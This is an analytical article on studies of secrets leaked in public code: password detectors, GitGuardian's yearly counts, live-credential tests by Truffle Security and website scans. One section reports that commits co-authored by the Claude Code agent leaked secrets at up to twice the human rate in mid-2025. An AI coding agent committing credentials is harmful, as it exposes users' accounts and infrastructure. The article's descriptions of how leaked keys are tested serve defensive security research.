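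None of these owners had rewritten the history, but doing so might not have helped. Meli and colleagues tried both methods GitHub recommended on their own repositories, and could still recover deleted commits if they had the commits' identifiers, which were available from GitHub's public feed of events.

### Adding passwords

The 2019 study's biggest gap was passwords. *Automated Detection of Password Leakage from Public GitHub Repositories* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2022) tried to fill this gap with PassFinder, the two-network classifier that Lykousas and Patsakis later adapted. One network classifies the string itself and was trained on 58 million passwords leaked from LinkedIn, 25 million random strings and 16 million ordinary strings from popular GitHub projects. The other uses the six lines of code on either side of the string. PassFinder reports a password only if both networks classify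 it as one.

The researchers labelled 5,000 files by hand and found 395 passwords. PassFinder flagged 390 strings, 318 of them correctly, for a precision of 81.5% and a recall of 80.5%. A set of patterns from a popular open-source scanner flagged 3,621 strings, 224 of them correctly, for a precision of 6.2%.

For 75 days in the summer of 2021, Feng and colleagues ran PassFinder on newly uploaded files in ten programming languages. It reported 142,479 passwords in 64,045 repositories, or about 1,900 a day. Of the 4,000 they reviewed by hand, 820 weren't passwords, 42 were passwords used only for tests or demonstrations, and 3,138 looked sensitive. That suggests about 112,000 sensitive passwords in the full set. Like the 2019 team, they did not test any of the passwords.

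The 64,045 repositories are 11.9% of those the researchers examined. This percentage can't be applied to GitHub as a whole, because they examined only files that matched searches such as "@gmail.com password". The choice of searches also affected which kinds of password turned up. One group of queries consisted of email domains, which helps explain why 72% of the sensitive passwords were for email accounts. Another 395 were for databases, servers and similar infrastructure, and 89 of those came with a public server address, so a stranger would have known where to try them.

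Owners reacted to leaked passwords much as they had to leaked keys. After 16 days, 82% of the passwords were still in place, and again nobody had rewritten the history. About 76% of the leaking repositories had no stars, forks or watchers. Because there was no control group, this doesn't show that leaks were concentrated in neglected projects. Most GitHub repositories may have none either.

PassFinder would have missed the web shop's password, plum-Kettle-42, because it checks only quoted strings in program code, and the password was unquoted in a settings file. Lykousas and Patsakis extended the method to cover such cases by adding patterns for connection strings and including configuration formats such as JSON and YAML. They crawled the search pages on GitHub's website because its API no longer let them search the whole site at once. Between May and October 2021 they collected about 30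 million files.

Their detector classified 2,093,488 strings as passwords. They removed 425,071 that looked machine-generated, such as API keys and hashes, and 280,750 that were on lists of default passwords. That left 1,387,667 passwords from 294,975 developers, and only 439,204 of those passwords were distinct. Some of the repeats come from teams that share a password and from tests that reuse one. 79% of developers had leaked just one password, but one developer had leaked 1,718 different ones, apparently for testing.

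The study was designed to test whether developers choose better passwords than other people, and on the whole they do. Only 53% of the developers' passwords had ten characters or fewer, compared with 82% in a sample of 10 million from earlier leaks of user accounts. A standard strength estimator also rated the developers' passwords as harder to guess, though a slightly larger share of them fell into its weakest class, perhaps because many database servers accept any password. Strength offers little protection here, because anyone can read a password that is on public GitHub in plain text.

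### Scans from 2025 and 2026

Recent academic scans have mostly been narrower than the 2019 study. The Android keystore search covered GitHub widely but looked for one kind of credential. In *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used 910 patterns and a series of filters to look for many kinds of secret, including passwords. However, they searched only 4,280 repositories, taken from a ranking of GitHub's most popular projects in July 2023. They found secrets in 24.78% of those repositories.

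| Scan | Repositories | Looked for | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meli and colleagues, snapshot | 3,374,973 with a licence | 19 types, no passwords | 1.5% |
| Meli and colleagues, search | 681,784 that matched keywords | 19 types, no passwords | 16% |
| Feng and colleagues | 539,012 that matched keywords | mainly passwords | 11.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4,280 of the most popular | 910 patterns, passwords included | 24.8% |

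The middle two rows depend on the choice of keywords and can't be generalized to GitHub as a whole. Neither team in the first and last rows picked its repositories by keyword, yet one rate is 16 times the other. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the repositories averaged about 685 files in the snapshot and 720 in the popular set. The wider range of secrets must explain part of it. False alarms also contribute, as about 9% of the strings in a hand-checked GitHub sample weren't secrets. Popular projects may also contain more private keys used only for testing. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports GitGuardian's rate for 2024 as 4.61% of 69.6 million public repositories, which lies between the two.

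Zhou and colleagues also didn't test credentials, but they sent 3,906 emails to the owners of leaking projects on GitHub and two other platforms. Of the 205 who replied, 12 confirmed that their secrets still worked, even though most of the projects were over a year old. The replies can't establish the share of leaked secrets that still work, because few owners answered, and those who had already dealt with a leak may have been more or less likely to answer than those who hadn't.

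Scans that skip the checks can easily produce much larger numbers. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reports that Gitleaks flagged 803,293 generic API keys and 26,179 private keys in a collection of open-source Android projects. The API keys were mostly in .txt and .rsp files. Zhou and colleagues also found an unusually high rate of apparent secrets in .rsp files in the Python packages they scanned, which they attributed to tests of encryption algorithms. Many of the 803,293 apparent API keys are therefore probably test data that never gave access to anything.

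## Annual counts of newly leaked secrets

The academic scans each covered one snapshot or a few months and looked for different things, so they can't show whether leaks are becoming more common. GitGuardian has scanned every public commit on GitHub since 2017 and publishes a total for each calendar year. Its current series has about 11 million new secrets in 2021, 14 million in 2022, 18 million in 2023, 21 million in 2024 and 29 million in 2025. The 2025 total of 28,649,024 was 34% higher than the 2024 total, the largest one-year increase the company has recorded.

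### How GitGuardian gets its total

GitGuardian runs every public commit through several hundred detectors, some for specific secrets and some for generic ones. The specific detectors use known prefixes and checksums (characters computed from the rest of the key, which a random string will almost never match). *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (GitGuardian, 2025) puts the false alarm rate for generic detectors at about 20%, which the company accepts in order to miss fewer real secrets.

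The next steps remove false alarms. For detectors prone to them, GitGuardian counts a secret only if its first occurrence was "valid". It doesn't apply this check to detectors for distinctive formats, such as Amazon keys. If "valid" means working here, as it usually does in GitGuardian's reports, the yearly total includes both working credentials and secrets that match a format but may not work, in unknown proportions.

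A machine-learned filter called False Positive Remover then reads the surrounding code and discards strings that look like secrets but probably aren't. It also removes some borderline cases, including test credentials. GitGuardian reports that the filter's precision is 99% or more in internal evaluations. That would be far higher than the 19% that Basak and colleagues measured for an older version of the company's scanner, though the two figures come from different files.

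Finally, the company manually removes repositories with abnormal leak rates, such as one where a program commits a secret every minute. A single repository like that would add 525,600 secrets in a year, nearly 2% of the 2025 total. Excluding it makes sense, but the count then depends partly on what the company considers abnormal.

GitGuardian does not report recall for the whole process, so nobody can correct the total for missed secrets. Changes in recall could also distort the trend. If recall rose from 60% to 65% between two years, the count would rise by about 8% even if the number of leaks stayed the same.

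### Two figures for 2024

The 2025 edition reported 23,770,171 newly leaked secrets in 2024, up 25% from 2023. For the 2026 edition, GitGuardian reprocessed the 2024 data with its stricter filter. It gives the revised total only as 21 million, but the 34% increase it reports for 2025 implies about 21.4 million, 10% below the original.

Leaks therefore rose by 34% in 2025 measured against the revised figure, or by 21% measured against the figure GitGuardian originally published. The 34% rate is the better comparison because both years went through the same filter, but the company describes it as an increase "from our previous report", which gave the higher, unrevised figure. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* still quotes the original figure in September 2026, with the caveat that it is a vendor's measurement and not a census.

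Almost all the secrets that the stricter filter removed were generic. In the 2025 edition, 58% of the secrets counted for 2024 were generic, or about 13.8 million, and 10.0 million were specific. In the 2026 edition, 53.7% of the secrets for the same year were generic, or 11.5 million, and 9.9 million were specific. The stricter filter therefore removed about one in six generic secrets.

GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, so it is odd that the specific count for 2024 moved so little. Either the company didn't run the new detectors on data from earlier years, or they found little there, which is plausible for services that few people used in 2024. If it didn't run them, some of the growth in 2025 comes from looking for more kinds of secret.

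Combining the company's percentages and totals gives this breakdown:

| | 2024, revised | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific secrets | 9.9 million | 15.9 million | +60% |
| Generic secrets | 11.5 million | 12.8 million | +11% |
| All new secrets | 21.4 million | 28.65 million | +34% |
| Public commits | 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion | +43% |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 15.7 | 14.8 | −6% |

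Specific secrets account for more than four fifths of the increase. Part of this is relabelling, since a key that a generic detector used to catch may now have its own detector. A new detector raises the total count only when it finds keys that every older detector missed, and GitGuardian doesn't say how often that happened.

### More code or more carelessness

The last two rows of the table show that public commits grew faster than leaked secrets from 2024 to 2025, so the number of secrets per commit fell by 6%. The growth in commits is more than enough to explain the increase in secrets. If the new detectors inflated the 2025 count, the real fall per commit was larger.

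GitGuardian instead emphasises growth since 2021. Over those four years, the annual number of new secrets rose by 152% and the number of active public developers by 98%. In 2025 alone, however, the number of new secrets did not grow faster than the number of developers.

| Year | New secrets | Active developers | Secrets per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 million | 11.5 million | 1.0 |
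| 2022 | 14 million | 13.3 million | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 18 million | 15.0 million | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.4 million | 17.1 million | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 28.65 million | 22.8 million | 1.3 |

Secrets per developer rose by about a quarter up to 2024, then stopped rising the next year, when the total had its largest jump. The number also varies widely among developers. The 2025 edition found that 15% of commit authors had leaked a secret in 2024. If commit authors are the same people as active developers, that edition's total implies that those who leaked anything leaked about nine secrets each.

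GitGuardian calls the number of secrets per repository "remarkably stable" but gives no figures. The share of active public repositories with at least one secret rose from 3.7% in 2022 to 4.4% in 2023 and 4.6% in 2024, according to the 2025 edition, and the 2026 edition gives 5.6% for 2025. Both statements can be true if leaks are spreading to more repositories, with fewer secrets in each affected repository. The stricter filter can't explain the rise, because it should have lowered the share. The new detectors might explain some of it.

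How fast the amount of code grew is also uncertain. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* puts the year's commits at about half of GitGuardian's 1.94 billion, and GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report gives growth of 25.1%, compared with GitGuardian's 42.7%, so the two companies evidently count different things. At GitHub's growth rate, secrets per commit would have risen by 7% instead of falling by 6%. GitGuardian's figure is the better match for its own count of secrets because it covers the commits the company scanned. But the direction of such a small change depends on which company's commit count is used, so it is safer to conclude only that the leak rate changed far less than the amount of code.

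Developers could have become more careless even though the leak rate per commit stayed about the same, because GitHub's push protection blocks some leaks before GitGuardian can count them. After GitHub turned push protection on by default in 2024, GitGuardian saw a sharp drop in leaked OpenAI keys and GitHub app keys, both of which have fixed prefixes. It saw no such drop for MySQL and MongoDB credentials, which have no standard prefix, and leaks of Google API keys increased even though those do have one. Truffle Security estimates that push protection roughly halves the rate at which the credentials it recognises reach public code.

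The developers are also largely different people from one year to the next. According to GitGuardian, 54% of those active in 2025 made their first commit that year. The other 10.5 million or so had been active before. Since 17.1 million developers were active in 2024, at least 6.6 million of them made no public commits in 2025. A yearly average therefore can't show whether individual developers got better or worse at keeping secrets out of code.

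### Commits co-authored by Claude Code

GitGuardian's first takeaway in the 2026 edition is that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian identified these commits by the line Claude Code normally adds to the commit message to name itself as co-author.

Neither percentage is quite what it appears to be. GitGuardian describes the 1.5% as the share of commits that contained an exposed credential, but its totals give the same number by a different route:

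28.65 million secrets / 1.94 billion commits = 0.0148, or about 1.5%

This figure is the number of new secrets per commit, so a commit that adds an environment file with four new keys adds four to the count of secrets but only one to the count of commits. If the commits that leaked secrets contained two new ones on average, only 0.74% of commits leaked any. The 3.2% seems to have been calculated the same way, because Claude Code's commits made up 0.4% of the total and 0.9% of the leaks, which works out to about 3.3 secrets per 100 commits.

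The yearly figure also conflicts with the monthly ones. GitGuardian's monthly rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, and a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. Rounding could hide a gap that small only if every month had been close to the peak, and by December the rate was down to 13 per 1,000. December also carries a lot of weight, because the number of commits co-authored by Claude Code grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. The total for the year was about 7.8 million. Even if all the commits before December had leaked at the August rate, the yearly rate would have been:

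(2.16 × 13 + 5.60 × 31) / 7.76 = 26 per 1,000, or 2.6%

The true average must be lower still, because the rate fell steadily through the autumn. GitGuardian probably calculated the yearly and monthly figures differently. The baselines also differ. The peak of 31 per 1,000 was 2.4 times the rate for commits by humans alone, so that rate was about 13 per 1,000. The yearly baseline, which covers all commits, is nearly 15.

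The monthly figures are more informative. Claude Code's commits leaked secrets at well over twice the human rate in August 2025 but at about the human rate in December, so "twice the baseline" is a fair summary of only part of the year.

One possible reason for the summer gap is that the commits were bigger. From April onward, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, and a commit with twice as many lines has more places for a secret to be. If leaks rise in proportion to lines, a ratio of 2.4 per commit becomes 1.2 per line, and most of the gap disappears. By the end of the year the two groups had similar commit sizes and similar leak rates, which also fits. (GitGuardian contradicts itself here, writing in one place that the sizes had evened out and in another that Claude Code's commits remained consistently larger.)

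Leaks may not rise in proportion to the number of lines committed. Thousands of lines of generated page layout are unlikely to contain a key, but a project's first commit often includes everything in the folder. GitGuardian describes a first commit of 21,986 files and more than 3.2 million lines that included the developer's command history, which contained GitHub access tokens. If people use Claude Code mainly to start new projects, their commits will be larger and riskier per line than a typical bug fix.

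The other explanation is who was using the tool. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) suggests that coding assistants attract people with little security training, who may ignore a warning or tell the assistant to put a key in the code. The company has no data on the experience of the people behind these commits. Meli and colleagues found that a developer's experience did little to predict leaks, although their measure of experience was crude. The leak rate also fell during the months when use of the tool grew fastest, so this explanation would require later users to have been more careful than early ones. That could be true if professional teams adopted the tool in the autumn, but nobody has shown that they did.

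GitGuardian also cites Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, as a possible reason for the decline. A better model may well have helped, but the rate peaked in July and August, before the release, and the mix of users and the size of commits were changing at the same time. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar-sized commits by the same developers before and after they started using the tool.

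Some of the "human" commits in the comparison group contain AI-written code, because developers can switch off the co-author line and code that an assistant suggests inside an editor may leave no trace in the commit. This would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Whatever its cause, the gap explains very little of the rise in the yearly total. Commits co-authored by Claude Code accounted for about 258,000 leaked secrets in 2025, while the total rose by about 7.3 million. Even if none of those leaks would have happened without the tool, they would make up less than 4% of the increase. AI assistants as a group could have had a much larger effect by increasing the amount of code people publish. GitGuardian favours this explanation, cautioning against treating one assistant as uniquely reckless and arguing that insecure habits spread as coding speeds up.

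An earlier comparison by the same company has a similar weakness. For the 2025 edition, GitGuardian found that 6.4% of 19,151 public repositories whose settings files turned on GitHub's assistant Copilot had leaked a secret, against 4.6% of all public repositories. Copilot was available in those repositories, but it may not have written the lines with the secrets. Someone who uses such a file to set up a shared development environment is also probably building working software, while many public repositories hold notes or coursework that never needed a password.

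GitGuardian acknowledged this problem for another result in the same report. Repositories that used a secrets manager, a service that stores secrets outside the code, also leaked secrets more often than average, at 5.1%. The company warned that the figures were not directly comparable, because such projects are more likely to handle secrets. The same caution applies to the Copilot figure.

### Leaked keys for AI services

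AI can also add to leaks more directly, because every new service a program calls needs another key. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% on 2024. These made up about 4.5% of all new secrets, up from 3.3% a year earlier, and accounted for about 8% of the increase in the total.

The count in this category depends heavily on what the detectors cover. Many of the 105 new detectors were for AI services, and GitGuardian reports that the number of AI detectors grew by 80%, nearly the same as the 81% growth in leaks. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes the growth in leaks hard to interpret as a change in what developers did. The total is also hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's statement that AI services accounted for 3.4% of specific secrets. That would be only about 540,000, so the larger count must include something else, perhaps generic secrets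 or repeated occurrences.

Figures for single services avoid part of this problem, and they vary widely. Leaked keys for the Chinese model developer DeepSeek rose from about 5,000 in 2024 to 113,000 in 2025, when its models became popular worldwide. Leaked keys for Hugging Face, a long-established site for sharing models, stayed at about 130,000. Elon Musk's xAI had 6,273. These figures seem to reflect which services people adopted much more than any change in how they handle keys.

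Other fast-growing types of secret belong to services that developers use alongside a model. Keys for OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models through one key, grew faster than those found by any other specific detector. Keys for Supabase, a hosted database popular for AI projects, appeared more than 248,600 times, roughly eleven times as often as in 2024. MCP configuration files, which hardly anyone used before 2025, contained another 24,008 unique secrets.

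GitGuardian's growth percentages for small services need care because its publications disagree. Its report gives the increase for Brave Search keys as 1,255%, while a post on its blog gives 135%. For several other services, the blog's figure is roughly 100 points higher than the report's, which would happen if the report gave the increase and the blog gave the new level as a percentage of the old.

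New services are at a disadvantage because GitHub can block a key only after it has learned the key's format. A popular new provider's keys can therefore leak for months before push protection covers them. GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026), from August, added detection of keys for Lovable, an AI service for building apps, and GitHub forwards any it finds in public repositories to the company. GitGuardian was already counting commits made with Lovable in 2025, although Lovable's API keys may be newer than that. The same update extended the list of secrets that push protection blocks by default, which should reduce some kinds of leak in the second half of 2026.

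### Other organisations' counts and the data for 2026

No other organisation publishes a comparable yearly series. GitHub's figure of 39 million is for 2024 alone, so it can't confirm a trend. GitHub doesn't say whether that total includes private repositories or uploads that push protection blocked.

Of the 543,699 live credentials in Truffle Security's data, just under 200,000 reached GitHub after push protection became the default. The dates of these leaks are not a reliable guide to the trend, because the owners of older credentials have had longer to revoke them. Recent years would account for more of the collection than earlier ones even if the number of leaks per year had never changed.

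GitGuardian has not yet published a total for 2026. The last edition of its report came out in March, and *GitGuardian Agents Analysis* (McDaniel, 2026), an October post on the company's blog, still cited the 2025 total of 28.65 million.

The amount of code, at least, has grown substantially since then. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the October edition of its annual report, reported record numbers of commits and pushes. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) gives totals of 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) for the year to 30 September. The push total is hard to compare with the previous year's 986 million because GitHub called that number both pushes and commits. Merged pull requests are probably a better guide. Their monthly average rose two and a half times,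 from 43.2 million in the 2025 edition to about 108 million in the 2026 one. If public commits grew at a similar pace, the next yearly total of leaked secrets could be far above 29 million even if the leak rate per commit fell.

Agents also write a much larger share of the code now. They started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, a figure Constantin (2026) also reports in *GitHub Universe*. In December 2025, when Claude Code's leak rate had fallen to the human rate, its co-authored commits were only a little over 1% of an average month's public commits. That leak rate came from one tool a year ago, on models Anthropic has since replaced several times, so it is weak evidence about the code agents write today.

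## Scans that test whether leaked credentials still work

A leaked credential can do harm only while it works, and most of the counts so far include an unknown share that no longer work. Several scanning companies, and more recently a university team, have tested leaked credentials to estimate that share.

### Testing a key without using it

The usual test for an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key is a request called GetCallerIdentity, which returns the identity the key belongs to. The tester needs both the access key ID and the secret key. A program uses the secret key to compute a signature for the request and sends the signature with the ID. AWS looks up the ID, computes the signature from its own copy of the secret key and compares the two signatures. If they match, AWS returns a success code and the account number. If the owner has revoked the key, it returns an error. The request changes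 nothing in the account and needs no permissions, so a working key passes even if it can do nothing else.

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of keys exposed on websites, used requests of this kind for 14 services. Some can return more sensitive data than Amazon's. The test for the payment company Stripe requests a business's charges, so a successful reply may contain payment records. Databases have no equivalent request, so a tester has to log in.

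Passing the test shows only that the service accepts the credential. AWS restricts some leaked keys without revoking them, and those keys still pass (see "AWS Key Quarantine is Not Revocation" on Truffle Security's blog, *The Dig*). A key that fails may still work, because the service may have blocked the tester. Demir and colleagues think three of the 14 services blocked their address during repeated testing.

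Meli and colleagues didn't test keys because of worries about bills and quotas, which barely apply to GetCallerIdentity. The owner's lack of consent is harder to dismiss. An owner who sees the request in a log also can't tell whether it came from a researcher or a thief, since both make the same request. For Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, researchers planted decoy AWS keys that raise an alarm when used. The decoy on GitHub had 43 hits in an hour, the one on GitLab had two, and the one on Bitbucket had none in 48 hours. Most of the hits were GetCallerIdentity requests.

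The main argument for testing is that owners need warnings they can trust. Demir and colleagues found 1,748 live credentials among about 2 million candidates, so warning owners about every candidate would have produced more than 1,100 false alarms for each valid warning. They reviewed each test's code before running it, recorded only whether the service accepted the credential, and kept none of the replies.

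Testers tend to interpret limits like these loosely, although a test that only checks whether a credential works is much easier to defend. JFrog, another company that sells security scanning, describes its test requests as minimal but also used them to look up each token's permissions and, where possible, its owner. Demir and colleagues found that their 119 live GitHub tokens could reach 4,270 private repositories. They write that they never used a credential to access privileged information, but they could not have counted those repositories without the tokens.

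### 543,699 credentials in The Stack v3

In September 2026, Truffle Security published the largest live test of public code so far, which found 543,699 working credentials. The test covered the 224.6 million repositories in The Stack v3, a collection of 58.5 billion files for training language models. The crawl ended on 7 August 2025, and Truffle Security tested the candidate credentials almost a year later, on 27 and 28 July 2026.

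Truffle Security had no commit history, so it dated each leak by when the file last changed, using the earliest date if a credential appeared in several files. A later edit can therefore make a leak look more recent than it was.

| File last changed | GitHub's protection at the time | Live credentials | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | No free alerts for all public repositories | 245,959 | 45.2% |
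| March 2023 to February 2024 | Free alerts, with push protection arriving as an option | 97,897 | 18.0% |
| From 29 February 2024 | Push protection on by default | 199,843 | 36.8% |

Truffle Security gives the median age as 784 days and says this is the time up to the test, which can't be right. The date 784 days before the test is in early June 2024, so half of the credentials would have to have leaked after that, but only 36.8% leaked after 29 February 2024. Counting back from the end of the crawl instead gives mid-June 2023, which fits the table. Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026) also supports this reading, because it dates the oldest credential to June 2009 and gives its age as 16.1 years, an age it reached in the summer of 2025, not 2026. If the company did measure ages to the end of the crawl, the median credential had leaked about 1,138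 days, or just over three years, before it passed the test.

How many credentials survive depends heavily on who issued them. Linuxiac gives these figures from the study:

| Credential | Found | Live | Share live |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm token (for publishing JavaScript packages) | 101,886 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Hugging Face token | 30,437 | 15 | 0.05% |
| GitHub token | 73,048 | 260 | 0.4% |
| MySQL connection string | 2,421 | 1,806 | 75% |
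| PostgreSQL connection string | 12,985 | 11,465 | 88% |

Truffle Security attributes this to automatic revocation. GitHub and npm can cancel their own tokens as soon as they find them in public. A PostgreSQL password works on one server, and only the people who run that server can change it. GitHub also forwards leaked keys to other companies that issued them, but it doesn't require those companies to revoke anything. One AWS key that still worked was in a file last changed in November 2009.

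The database percentages probably overstate the share of all leaked database passwords that still work. SecretBench has 9,970 candidate database and server addresses from 818 repositories, so the 12,985 PostgreSQL strings are almost certainly a small selection of those in 224 million repositories. Truffle Security may have left out placeholders and strings whose servers never answered. In that case, 88% is the share that still work among passwords for servers that are still running.

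By default, push protection lets through 51.8% of the live credentials. It blocks the largest group, 69,041 keys for Google Cloud service accounts (accounts that belong to programs instead of people), but not the next two, 51,067 connection strings for MongoDB databases and 33,343 Google API keys. GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* lists private keys and connection strings in the same generic group, and push protection for that group is off by default. The gap for Google API keys is deliberate. A key for Google Maps is supposed to appear in a web page, while a key for Google's Gemini models lets a stranger spend the owner's money. Both begin with the same six characters, so they can't be distinguished by a pattern.

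The 51.8% is a share of the credentials that still work, which excludes nearly all the npm and GitHub tokens because their issuers had already cancelled them. Nearly two thirds of the live credentials also leaked before push protection became the default. The figure therefore doesn't show that push protection misses half of all new leaks.

### Why survivors are misleading

Truffle Security claims that leaks are denser than ever. It divides the live credentials from each year by the number of files last changed that year, and gets 3.72 per million files for 2014, 9.54 for 2022, 11.09 for 2023 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025. Dividing by files is sensible because the collection has 451 million files from 2014 and 10.4 billion from 2024. But owners have had eleven more years to revoke credentials from 2014 than those from 2025, so revocation could explain some of the rise.

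Suppose that developers publish 10 million files every year, containing 100 leaked credentials. Sixty are tokens that the issuer revokes within a day. The other 40 are database passwords, and each year owners change a fifth of those that still work. None of these numbers ever changes. A researcher then tests everything that leaked over the past ten years:

| When it leaked | Leaked | Still live | Live per million files |
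|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years ago | 100 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| 5 years ago | 100 | 13.1 | 1.31 |
| 3 years ago | 100 | 20.5 | 2.05 |
| 2 years ago | 100 | 25.6 | 2.56 |
| 1 year ago | 100 | 32.0 | 3.20 |

The density of live credentials rises more than sevenfold although developers leak exactly as much as they always did.

The median age is just as misleading. About 143 credentials from the ten years still work, and their median age is three years. Yet the median time to revocation is less than a day, because the issuer cancels 60 of every 100 credentials on the day they leak. The median age leaves out those 60 because they no longer work. It also depends on how fast the amount of code grows. If the number of files developers published doubled each year, most of the surviving credentials would be recent and their median age would drop, even if nobody revoked credentials any faster.

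### Following the same credentials over time

Leon, in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, tested 10,000 working secrets that Truffle Security had picked up from GitHub's public feed between 28 September and 17 October 2023. After 31 days of daily tests, 74% still worked. The title's "never" is therefore a guess about what happened later. Most owners who revoked a key did so in the first three days. More than half of the owners who removed a key from GitHub left it working.

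GitGuardian has tracked one group of credentials for much longer. Of those it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% were still valid in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian also describes the latter figure as 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022, which is a much broader claim, because the retest leaves out secrets that didn't work when first checked and those the company had no way to check. The company doesn't give the size of the group.

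GitLab and Bitbucket have less automatic protection than GitHub. Truffle Security scanned both in the autumn of 2025, found about 22,000 live secrets and reported them to the owners and to the services that issued them. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. Truffle Security also found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on the other two sites.

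| Credentials, all live at the start | Time followed | Still live |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 new leaks on GitHub, 2023 | 31 days | 74% |
| Working credentials from 2022, GitGuardian | to January 2025 | nearly 70% |
| The same group | to January 2026 | over 64% |
| 22,000 on GitLab and Bitbucket, some many years old | six months | 80.9% |

The groups differ too much to combine into a single curve, but owners generally either deal with a leak within days or leave it for years. The studies all miss credentials that stopped working before the first test, so a token that npm revokes within seconds would never have entered Leon's sample.

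The starting group matters for the same reason in an August 2026 study of AWS keys. *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Truffle Security had 64,024 unique access keys and rechecked 10,616 complete pairs. Of these pairs, 9,308 still worked, which is 88% of the pairs and 15% of the unique keys. If the pairs had all passed an earlier test, as the word "rechecked" suggests, neither percentage shows what share of leaked AWS keys still work.

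### Is the density of leaks at a record?

The density of live credentials rose 3.1-fold between 2014 and 2025. If developers had leaked credentials at a constant rate per file, owners would have needed to revoke about 10% of the surviving credentials each year to produce that rise. In GitGuardian's retest, the share of credentials that still worked fell from 70% to 64% in one year, which is a similar rate of about 9%. Over about eleven years, that rate alone would raise the density about 2.6-fold, leaving a further increase of roughly a fifth unexplained.

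After the same correction, the number of long-lived credentials leaked per file may well have fallen by about a tenth from 2023 to 2025, even though the uncorrected density rose by 5% to a record. With a constant leak rate and 9% of surviving credentials revoked each year, the density would have risen by about 17%.

These corrections are rough because they apply one company's retest to another company's collection. Copies also distort the densities, because Truffle Security counts each credential once, in the year of its earliest copy, but counts every file, including copies. If developers copy more code than they used to, recent densities are too low.

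In an older Truffle Security study of 3,240 npm packages that had leaked secrets, owners had revoked their keys in more than 22% of the packages from 2023, but in only 3% to 18% of those from earlier years. If recent leaks do get more attention, age matters less than in the example above. But the older packages may have entered the sample only because their keys had already survived for years, in which case their low revocation rates also reflect survivorship bias.

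A million files from 2025 do contain more working credentials than a million files from 2014, but this record density isn't good evidence that developers have become more careless.

### What push protection achieved

Truffle Security's other main claim is that push protection roughly halves leaks of the credentials it recognises. It bases this on a fall of about 53% in those leaks in the twelve months around when GitHub made push protection the default.

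This claim is better supported, because the survivor problem makes the fall look a little smaller than it was. Credentials that leaked after the change had slightly less time to be revoked before the test than those that leaked earlier, so slightly more of them should still have worked. Every credential was tested at least eleven months after the crawl, so the rush of revocations in the first few days was over for both groups.

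A more serious alternative explanation is that issuers may have started revoking keys faster. Demir and colleagues mention that Google Cloud automatically disables leaked keys, and Google's service account keys are the largest group of live credentials that push protection covers. If Google started disabling leaked keys, or got better at it, during the same twelve months, the number of live keys would have dropped even if developers leaked as many as before.

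One way to check is to compare credentials that push protection blocks with those it doesn't over the same period. GitGuardian's data allow a rough comparison, in which leaks of OpenAI and GitHub app keys fell sharply but leaks of database credentials did not. GitGuardian counted the credentials when they leaked, so later revocation can't explain the drop. Push protection therefore seems likely to have a substantial effect, though the exact figure of 53% is less certain.

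Blocking half of the leaks in some formats has a limited effect on the total. On average, about 8,200 of the credentials that still worked had leaked in each month of the year before the change, and about 11,600 in each month after it. The amount of code was growing, the later credentials had had less time to stop working, and push protection let many of the formats through.

### Keys on live websites

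A scan of repositories can't find secrets that enter the code only when a developer builds the website. Demir and colleagues looked for these in an archive of complete page loads from September 2025, which includes every script and data file that a browser fetches. The archive covered the landing pages of 11.9 million hostnames on 9.3 million domains.

TruffleHog flagged 557 types of credential. The researchers chose 14 services whose keys could do serious damage and tested about 2 million candidate credentials. Of these, 1,748 (0.09%) still worked.

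| Service | Candidates | Live | Share live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | 0.04% |
| Razorpay (payments) | 1,768 | 134 | 8% |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |
| All 14 services | about 2 million | 1,748 | 0.09% |

The 0.09% figure is a poor measure of how many leaked keys still work. It is low because TruffleHog's pattern for GitHub tokens accepted any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, and web pages contain many of these, such as session IDs and file hashes. (The paper gives GitHub's share as 0.0001%, but 119 out of 1.9 million is about 0.006%.) Excluding GitHub and Cloudflare, 1,609 of 7,518 candidates were live, or 21%.

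Telegram's tokens have a much more distinctive format, a number followed by a colon and a long key, so nearly everything the pattern flagged was a real token. The 85% measured for Telegram is therefore close to the true share of leaked tokens that still worked. Stripe's keys are also easy to recognise, and the researchers conclude that the 58% that failed were mostly real keys that somebody had already revoked or replaced.

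About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript files, and 62% of those were in bundles. A bundle is a single file that a build tool makes by combining a site's scripts. Developers often write only the name of a secret in their code, such as process.env.APIKEY, and keep the value in an environment file. When the tool builds the site, it can replace the name with the value, which puts the secret in a file that every visitor downloads.

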